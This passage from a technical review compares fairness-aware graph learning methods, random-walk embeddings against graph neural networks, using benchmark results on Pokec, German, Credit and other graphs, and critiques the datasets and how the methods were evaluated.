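| Credit, GCN | 73.8%, 11.93 | 75.0%, 4.73 |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6%, 11.31 | 74.8%, 4.85 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3%, 3.57 | 66.7%, 1.64 |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6%, 2.81 | 67.2%, 0.86 |

The gap fell by more than half in each case, and each training pass took about as long as for a plain network. But on Credit with GCN, the standard deviation over five runs was 4.63, almost as large as the gap. Leaving out the first step, the training on confident nodes, made most results fairer, and the Credit and Pokec-n results above leave it out.

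*One Fits All* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) infers groups from a model's mistakes instead. Its method, FairINV, is meant to cover several attributes in one training run, so that a bank whose policy changed from age to gender would not have to retrain its model. FairINV first trains an ordinary graph neural network. A second network, given the task labels, then divides the nodes into two groups that the first network's scores fit as badly as possible. FairINV repeats this search three times. It then trains the final network to keep both the average loss and the variance of the loss across the inferred groups low.

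On Pokec-n, FairINV had a parity gap of 1.24 points, compared with 2.26 for FairGNN in the same test. But these comparisons gave FairINV the real attribute as an input feature, to match the other methods, so the results do not show how well it works when the attribute is unknown. On German, the gap fell from 36.29 to 0.76, but the F1 score again matches that of a model that approves everyone.

Zhu and colleagues also measured one trained network's fairness gaps for several attributes. Some gaps were larger than those of a plain GCN. They attribute this to inferred groups that were unrelated to the attribute being tested. On Pokec-n, the network's decisions were extremely unfair by age, and FairINV did not help.

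### Can fairness improve when nobody knows the groups?

Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants without knowing their groups. The parity gap is 100 points if the approved people are exactly the members of group A, and zero if half of each group is approved. The data and decisions are the same in both cases, so a method that never uses the groups can't distinguish them. Only a model that gives everyone the same decision has zero gap no matter how the applicants are divided into groups.

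Any improvement therefore depends on the attribute leaving a trace that the method looks for. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Group-Free, because the groups it uncovers may not match the real ones, but the same objection applies to FairGNN-WOD. Grad2Fair and FairINV need the network to make worse mistakes about the disadvantaged group. If the labels record past discrimination, a network that reproduces it makes few mistakes about that group when judged against those labels, so Grad2Fair gives the group little extra weight.

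Zhu and colleagues also propose GradDist, a measure of bias that does not require knowing the groups. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of the misclassified nodes' gradients, divided by the full range of the gradients. On synthetic graphs, GradDist correlated with the amount of bias built into the data at 0.87 to 0.90. But any division in the data can produce two peaks, and real bias may not produce them. On Pokec-z, the two regions' gradients overlapped completely even though the GCN had a parity gap of 8.22 points, so GradDist would probably miss that bias.

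The experiments on all three methods used the test nodes' real attributes to measure the gap. A company would need a sample of people who disclose their attributes. If about half of each group is approved, 400 people per group are enough to measure the gap to within about 7 points, and 4,800 per group to within 2. The result could still be misleading if people who disclose their group differ from those who don't.

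Tuning also requires some knowledge of the groups. Raising λ in Grad2Fair made predictions fairer but less accurate, so a designer who could measure only accuracy would have no reason to raise it. Zhu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20 but do not explain how they chose among them. If they used the parity gap on validation nodes, the method depended on the attribute. A company with a large enough sample of known attributes to check the gap could also use part of it for training, as FairGNN does.

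### Unsupervised embeddings

No method seems to exist for learning fair unsupervised embeddings without the sensitive attribute. Zhu and colleagues' review of graph methods that work without it lists four earlier ones, all for graph neural networks. Grad2Fair and FairINV do not transfer directly because they find mistakes by comparing predictions with task labels.

FairGNN-WOD's autoencoder uses labels only for its penalty, so an engineer could drop the penalty and pass the inferred groups to Fairwalk or DeBayes, but the embeddings would then hide whatever division the autoencoder found. Another option is to give more weight to links that the embedding predicts badly. In a graph with strong homophily, many of these would be cross-group links, so the effect would resemble that of UGE's weights. But this would also give more weight to accidental links. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

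## Which approach does better when they are compared?

Few experiments run random-walk embeddings and end-to-end graph neural networks on the same data. In those that do, Fairwalk and CrossWalk usually have smaller parity gaps than a plain graph neural network but predict less accurately, and in node classification FairProp has smaller gaps and higher accuracy than either of them. The two largest tests, from 2024 and 2026, leave out DeBayes, MONET, UGE and the compositional filters, so the only unsupervised embeddings they cover are random-walk methods.

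### The 2024 benchmark

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* compared seven methods for group fairness: Fairwalk, CrossWalk, FairGNN, NIFTY, FairVGNN, and two that edit the graph, EDITS and FairEdit. It also compared three methods for individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results whatever their group. The graphs were the two regional Pokec networks, German, Credit, Recidivism and two new co-authorship networks, AMiner-S and AMiner-L. In the new networks, the task is to predict a researcher's field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of their institution. For each method, the benchmark used the settings with the lowest validation loss in a grid search and averaged the results of three runs.

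Each cell below gives AUC as a percentage, then the parity gap in points.

| Graph | DeepWalk | Fairwalk | CrossWalk | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 66.5, 5.5 | 64.9, 0.6 | 59.0, 1.8 | 64.2, 10.4 | 69.5, 2.1 | 62.6, 2.5 |
| Pokec-n | 61.9, 5.9 | 61.5, 0.3 | 63.0, 0.2 | 67.1, 14.7 | 68.5, 8.1 | 66.8, 2.4 |
| German | 56.9, 10.4 | 54.1, 3.4 | 51.4, 0.4 | 67.4, 32.4 | 52.9, 14.2 | 62.9, 0.3 |
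| Credit | 53.6, 6.7 | 55.5, 6.2 | 54.5, 6.4 | 62.6, 20.6 | 56.7, 2.5 | 61.9, 12.5 |
| Recidivism | 87.2, 6.5 | 72.1, 4.7 | 82.9, 5.1 | 84.6, 8.5 | 92.9, 7.5 | 85.6, 7.9 |
| AMiner-S | 73.6, 6.8 | 65.4, 3.1 | 64.4, 3.6 | 82.0, 7.3 | 86.2, 5.4 | 79.3, 3.3 |
| AMiner-L | 82.7, 6.4 | 88.7, 4.3 | 89.7, 5.6 | 86.8, 6.8 | out of memory | 86.6, 5.9 |

Fairwalk or CrossWalk had the smallest gap of any model on five of the seven graphs, but the highest AUC only on AMiner-L. FairVGNN had the highest AUC on both Pokec graphs and on Credit, with gaps of 5 to 10 points.

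Much of this fairness advantage over the GCN is present without any correction, since plain DeepWalk had a smaller gap than the GCN on every graph. According to the benchmark, this is partly because the walk methods never receive the node features and so can't pick up the bias in them. Fairwalk's correction improved on DeepWalk by between 0.5 points (on Credit) and 7 points (on German).

Some of the small parity gaps come from embeddings that predict little better than chance, since random predictions have no parity gap on average. On German and Credit, the walk methods' AUC was between 51 and 57, where 50 is chance. On Recidivism, where DeepWalk predicted well, Fairwalk reduced the gap by 1.8 points but lowered AUC by 15 points.

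The walk methods did best on AMiner-L, the largest graph, with 129,726 researchers. Both were more accurate than the GCN there and had smaller gaps, while FairGNN, FairVGNN, EDITS and FairEdit all ran out of memory.

The smallest gaps in the table are probably understated. Fairwalk's gap of 0.60 on Pokec-z has a standard deviation of 1.89 over three runs. If every run's gap were zero or more, the standard deviation could be at most 1.04, from gaps of 1.8, 0 and 0. The researchers probably averaged the differences with their signs, so that a run favouring one region cancelled a run favouring the other. For example, differences of +2.5, +0.6 and −1.3 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.9, but the average size of the gap is 1.5. The same problem affects both walk methods on Pokec-n and CrossWalk on German.

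The benchmark also measured how much prediction quality differs between the groups, and the better graph neural networks had small differences. On German, the difference was 2.9 points for the GCN, compared with 10.6 for Fairwalk and 16.8 for CrossWalk. On the two Pokec graphs, FairGNN's difference was at most 0.2 points.

The benchmark recommends Fairwalk and CrossWalk for users who care most about parity and equal opportunity, and less about accuracy and speed. It recommends FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit or NIFTY for balancing fairness with accuracy, and FairGNN for doing reasonably well on all three fairness measures. These recommendations rest on each method's average rank over the graphs it could handle. EDITS and FairEdit ran on only three graphs, so their ranks are not comparable with those of Fairwalk, which ran on all seven.

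### Tests from 2026

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with other methods, including Fairwalk and CrossWalk, on three tasks. The first table gives accuracy and then the parity gap for node classification. APPNP is the plain network that FairProp builds on.

| Graph | APPNP | Fairwalk | CrossWalk | FairGNN | DAB-GNN | FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9%, 3.5 | 73.4%, 1.5 | 73.6%, 3.1 | 79.9%, 2.9 | 79.6%, 4.6 | 80.8%, 0.4 |
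| Recidivism | 67.1%, 18.4 | 60.8%, 14.0 | 60.6%, 16.1 | 54.0%, 10.8 | 63.3%, 8.7 | 66.8%, 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6%, 5.2 | 63.1%, 4.3 | 63.1%, 5.2 | 53.9%, 5.0 | 66.5%, 3.9 | 67.2%, 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7%, 6.6 | 61.6%, 4.4 | 62.3%, 4.9 | 52.8%, 4.4 | 65.1%, 4.6 | 67.3%, 0.2 |

Fairwalk's fairness gap was 1 to 4 points smaller than APPNP's, and its accuracy was 4.5 to 7.5 points lower. On the Pokec graphs, its gap varied by more than 3 points between runs, so the improvement there is uncertain. On Credit, it was less accurate than a model that approves everyone. FairProp was more accurate than Fairwalk and had a smaller gap on all four graphs.

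End-to-end training does not guarantee this lead. On the Pokec graphs, FairGNN had about the same gap as Fairwalk, but its accuracy was about 9 points lower and close to chance. FairGNN's accuracy was about 70% in its original experiments, which used region instead of gender as the sensitive attribute.

The next table covers node regression, where the models predict a number. Each cell gives the average error, then the difference between the groups' average predictions.

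| Method | GermanCredit (credit score) | Pokec-z (profile completion) | Pokec-n (profile completion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 0.404, 0.089 | 0.199, 0.091 | 0.199, 0.152 |
| FairProp | 0.481, 0.000 | 0.200, 0.000 | 0.199, 0.000 |
| Fairwalk | 0.445, 0.017 | 0.478, 0.055 | 0.472, 0.100 |
| CrossWalk | 0.429, 0.021 | 0.478, 0.057 | 0.471, 0.109 |
| FairGNN | 0.415, 0.070 | 0.600, 0.100 | 1.826, 0.453 |
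| EDITS | 0.414, 0.024 | 0.587, 0.006 | 0.586, 0.020 |

On Pokec-z, Fairwalk's gap was 40% smaller than APPNP's, but its error was 2.4 times as large. The task, predicting how complete a member's profile is, probably favours networks that use features, because the features describe the fields that members fill in. Fairwalk uses only friendships.

Even so, Fairwalk predicted profile completion more accurately than FairGNN, EDITS, FairGAT, FairINV and DAB-GNN. Kariotakis and Konar had adapted these five methods from classification by replacing the final layer. The large differences in this table therefore reflect whether a method suits regression more than which family it belongs to.

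No method was clearly best on GermanCredit. Compared with APPNP, Fairwalk had a gap about four-fifths smaller but an error 10% larger, and FairProp had no gap but an error 19% larger. EDITS had a gap of 0.024 with almost no increase in error.

Random-walk methods come closest to graph neural networks on link prediction, perhaps because the task is to predict the graph itself. On the three citation networks, Fairwalk's AUC was within 0.004 of APPNP's, and its dyadic gap was slightly smaller on two of them (0.024 against 0.031 on Cora, and 0.071 against 0.081 on PubMed). FairAdj, which learns new edge weights inside a graph neural network, had a higher AUC and a smaller gap than Fairwalk on all three. FairProp's gap was at most 0.003, but its AUC was 0.008 to 0.019 below Fairwalk's.

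In *k-hop Fairness*, a plain GCN predicted links between political blogs with an AUC of 0.89 and a parity gap of 0.20, beating plain node2vec on both measures. Fairwalk and CrossWalk had smaller gaps than the GCN but were much less accurate. Plain random walks are therefore not always fairer than plain graph neural networks, although they were throughout the 2024 benchmark.

Other recent tests cover only one family. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compared FairGNN, NIFTY and two newer training methods with three methods that alter the data, using nine graphs, but included no random-walk method. Neither of the two large cross-family tests trained a probe on the end-to-end models' embeddings, so they don't show which family hides the sensitive attribute better. The closest evidence comes from the older FIPR experiment, where a probe could still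 identify a blog's party after training had made the predicted links nearly fair.

### Why the comparison is uneven

DeepWalk and Fairwalk use only the edges, while a graph neural network also uses the features, which can contain both useful information and bias. The 2024 benchmark doesn't include a graph neural network without features, which could separate the effect of the features from that of the method. Kariotakis and Konar also left out plain DeepWalk, so we can't tell from their results how much of Fairwalk's smaller gap comes from its correction.

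*Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* tests a version of Fairwalk that runs inside graph neural networks. This version has the same features as the methods it is compared with, but the results don't show how a random-walk embedding would perform.

Studies also tune their models differently. On Pokec-z, the GCN in the 2024 benchmark had an AUC of 64.2% and a parity gap of 10.4 points. The GCN that Qian and colleagues trained for the same task, with the same sensitive attribute, had an AUC of 74.9% and a parity gap of 4.8 points. The difference in AUC is nearly as large as that between the best and worst methods on Pokec-z in the benchmark. Part of the difference in parity gap comes from Qian and colleagues' selection rule, which picks the fairest version among the accurate ones. Plain DeepWalk would do worse than their GCN on both measures.

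The benchmark chose settings by the lowest validation loss, which also tends to favour weak fairness corrections, because making a model fairer usually raises its loss. This matters for CrossWalk, whose parameter α can make a group easier or harder to identify.

Kariotakis and Konar ran competing methods with their published settings where these existed. For APPNP and FairProp, they set γ, the weight of the starting vectors, to 0.1 on most graphs, 0.3 on Recidivism and 0.5 for regression on Pokec. Oldenburg and colleagues list only one configuration for Fairwalk in their link prediction tests.

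Graphs with the same name can also be different graphs. The table shows the number of edges reported for three of them.

| Graph | *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* | Qian and colleagues | Kariotakis and Konar |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 24,970 | 21,742 | 10,122 |
| Credit | 200,526 | 1,421,858 | 150,000 |
| Recidivism, also called Bail | 403,977 | 311,870 | 30,860 |

Some of these differences may come from counting each edge once in some versions and twice in others, but that can't explain a ninefold difference for Credit, which has 30,000 people in all three versions. In the last column, Credit and Recidivism have exactly five edges per person, which suggests that someone linked each person to the five most similar others. The choice of edges matters most for walk methods because they have no other input.

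The choice of fairness measure also matters, because papers on the two families usually report different ones. Both large tests that compared the families measured fairness only from predictions, as papers on end-to-end models do.

### What is wrong with the standard graphs

The German, Bail and Credit datasets were originally tables of people, which researchers turned into graphs by linking people with similar records. Qian and colleagues argue that these edges only repeat what the features already contain. In 2024 they tested this with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the edges. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap.

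| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4%, 7.3 | 71.5%, 36.7 | 69.8%, 1.8 | 70.4%, 4.8 |
| Bail | 88.1%, 0.8 | 84.5%, 7.4 | 84.5%, 7.3 | 77.7%, 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9%, 2.3 | 73.6%, 11.5 | 73.4%, 4.4 | 73.5%, 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2%, 2.8 | 69.4%, 4.8 | 66.0%, 2.4 | 64.5%, 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4%, 6.6 | 70.2%, 7.8 | 65.7%, 5.8 | 65.6%, 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3%, 4.0 | 72.0%, 2.0 | 70.3%, 1.9 | 62.4%, 6.2 |

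On Bail and Credit, the MLP was the most accurate and the fairest model. On German, it matched the GCN's accuracy with a fifth of its fairness gap. So most of the unfairness that fairness methods remove from these three graphs comes from edges that researchers added, and ignoring the edges works about as well as those methods or better.

Qian and colleagues also counted the edges between people with the same and different labels. From these counts we can compute the assortativity coefficient for the labels, which is 0 when links are unrelated to labels. It is 0.05 for German and 0.13 for Credit, so a customer's neighbours are almost no help in predicting whether the customer is a good risk. It is 0.50 for Bail, but the MLP's higher accuracy suggests that the features already contain what the links show about the labels.

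Qian and colleagues conclude that all six graphs lack informative edges, but their own results don't support this for the two Pokec graphs and NBA. The links in those graphs are real, and the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP. Their objection that message passing adds little bias for a fairness method to remove is stronger. The GCN's fairness gap was only 1 to 2 points larger than the MLP's on the Pokec graphs, and it was smaller on NBA. They also object that researchers created the Pokec labels by merging several kinds of job into two classes.

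These flaws make the cross-family results harder to interpret. On a graph that links similar records, Fairwalk receives only a rough summary of the features, while the methods it is compared with receive the features themselves. Neither of the large cross-family tests includes an MLP, which would show how much accuracy the features give without any graph.

### Replacement graphs, and who uses them

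Qian and colleagues proposed seven new graphs whose edges should both help prediction and add bias. Two are synthetic, with 5,000 nodes each. To make them, a program:

1. draws a group and a label for each node,
2. builds the node's features from two random vectors, one centred on a point that depends on the label and the other on a point that depends on the group,
3. links each pair of nodes with a probability that depends on both nodes' groups and labels.

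In the first synthetic graph, Syn-1, two nodes from group 0 with label 0 have a 0.8% chance of being linked, compared with 0.4% for two nodes from group 1 with label 0. A GCN correctly classified 95% of the label-0 nodes in group 0 and 79% of those in group 1. The links therefore help one group more than the other, and the graph's designer can control the size of this difference.

Three more graphs are edited versions of German, Bail and Credit. For German, Qian and colleagues deleted 4,000 edges between people with different labels and added 2,500 between people with the same label, which raises the label coefficient from 0.05 to about 0.44. For Credit, they report removing 30,000 edges, but the edge counts imply 300,000. The last two graphs come from Twitter. Sport links professional basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the player's sport as the label.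 Occupation links people in computer science and psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the field as the label.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8%, 1.8 | 87.0%, 11.0 | 85.1%, 1.8 | 80.2%, 15.8 |
| New German | 71.4%, 7.3 | 82.1%, 24.5 | 77.5%, 18.9 | 74.4%, 4.3 |
| Sport | 66.9%, 30.4 | 95.2%, 81.1 | 94.5%, 78.5 | 89.0%, 70.2 |
| Occupation | 78.6%, 21.4 | 81.7%, 25.2 | 80.9%, 22.8 | 78.1%, 20.9 |

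The methods differ much more clearly on Syn-1 than on the old graphs. FairGNN kept most of the accuracy that the edges provide and removed most of the gap, while NIFTY's gap was larger than the GCN's.

The edited graphs leak label information, because edges were deleted and added according to people's labels, presumably including those of the test nodes. The GCN's rise from 71.5% to 82.1% on German is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real credit data.

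Parity is a poor measure of fairness when the task is to predict a player's sport. In one racial group, 92% of players play the same sport, and only 7% of the other group play it, so a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 85.5 points. To reach parity, a model would have to assign many players to a sport they don't play. Equal opportunity is a better measure for this task, and the GCN's equal opportunity gap was only 3.5 points.

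Recent papers still rely on the old graphs. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (October 2025) reports a parity gap on German 98.8% smaller than a GCN's, although a model that approves everyone would remove the gap. *FairGC* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compresses a large graph into a small artificial one so that training takes less computation, uses Credit, Pokec-z, Pokec-n and AMiner-L. It tests Pokec with gender and region as separate sensitive attributes, which avoids a common source of confusion. SF-GNN, Grad2Fair and FairProp, also from 2026, all use Credit and at least one Pokec graph.

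### Computing cost

In the 2024 benchmark's timing test on Credit, Fairwalk and CrossWalk took longer than most graph neural networks but only slightly longer than DeepWalk. The fairness correction adds little time because it changes only which neighbour the walk picks. Skip-gram is the slow part. On Pokec-z, for example, 20 walks of 80 steps from each of the 67,796 users make about 108 million node visits, and a window of 10 nodes on each side gives up to 2.2 billion pairs per pass through the data.

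Among end-to-end methods, running time depends on the correction. FairProp's correction takes little time, since computing the group averages on Pokec-z requires roughly a tenth of the work of one round of message passing. EDITS was among the slowest methods in the benchmark because it optimises the whole graph.

Memory matters more on large graphs. Fairwalk, CrossWalk and NIFTY were the only group fairness methods that finished on all seven graphs in the benchmark. FairVGNN and FairSAD have no results for the Pokec graphs because they ran out of memory or took too long. Kariotakis and Konar used a graphics card with only 8 GB of memory, and a larger card might have let both methods finish.

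The graph neural network needs less storage. A walk embedding with 128 numbers per user needs about 8.7 million numbers for Pokec-z, while FairProp's network for node classification has about 18,000 trained weights. However, FairProp also needs every user's features and links whenever it makes a prediction.

### Reuse and retraining

Reuse is the main argument for an unsupervised embedding. The table compares the work that different changes require.

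| Change | Fairwalk embedding | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| New task | Train a small classifier on the stored vectors | Train the whole network on the new labels |
| New sensitive attribute | Run new walks and train new embeddings | Train again with the new groups |
| Equal opportunity instead of parity | Not possible in the embedding, which uses no labels | Change the penalty and train again, if the method has one |

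Sharing one embedding saves less computing than it seems to, because a network with 18,000 weights is quick to train. The larger benefit is that one team can hold everybody's gender or race, train the embedding and give other teams only the vectors. With FairProp, every team that makes predictions needs the sensitive attribute. Teams that receive only the vectors still need to know some people's gender or race to check whether their decisions are fair.

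A team using Fairwalk embeddings would need to check the fairness gap on each task, because Fairwalk's benefit varies between tasks. In Kariotakis and Konar's tests on Pokec-z, with gender as the sensitive attribute for both tasks, Fairwalk's gap was 17% smaller than APPNP's for predicting the field of work and 40% smaller for profile completion. If the team finds a gap, it can add a fairness penalty to its own classifier, but it then needs the same group data that an end-to-end model needs in training.

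Models trained end to end can adapt more easily to a different definition of fairness. Applying FairGNN's covariance penalty only to people with positive labels targets equal opportunity, and FIPR already has a version for it. FairProp is less flexible because its projection equalises the averages of whole groups. An equal opportunity version would have to average only the people with positive labels, and those labels are unknown at prediction time.

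Bose and Hamilton's compositional filters are the most flexible method when the sensitive attribute changes, although an attribute that was not part of the training still needs a new filter. Neither large test included this method.
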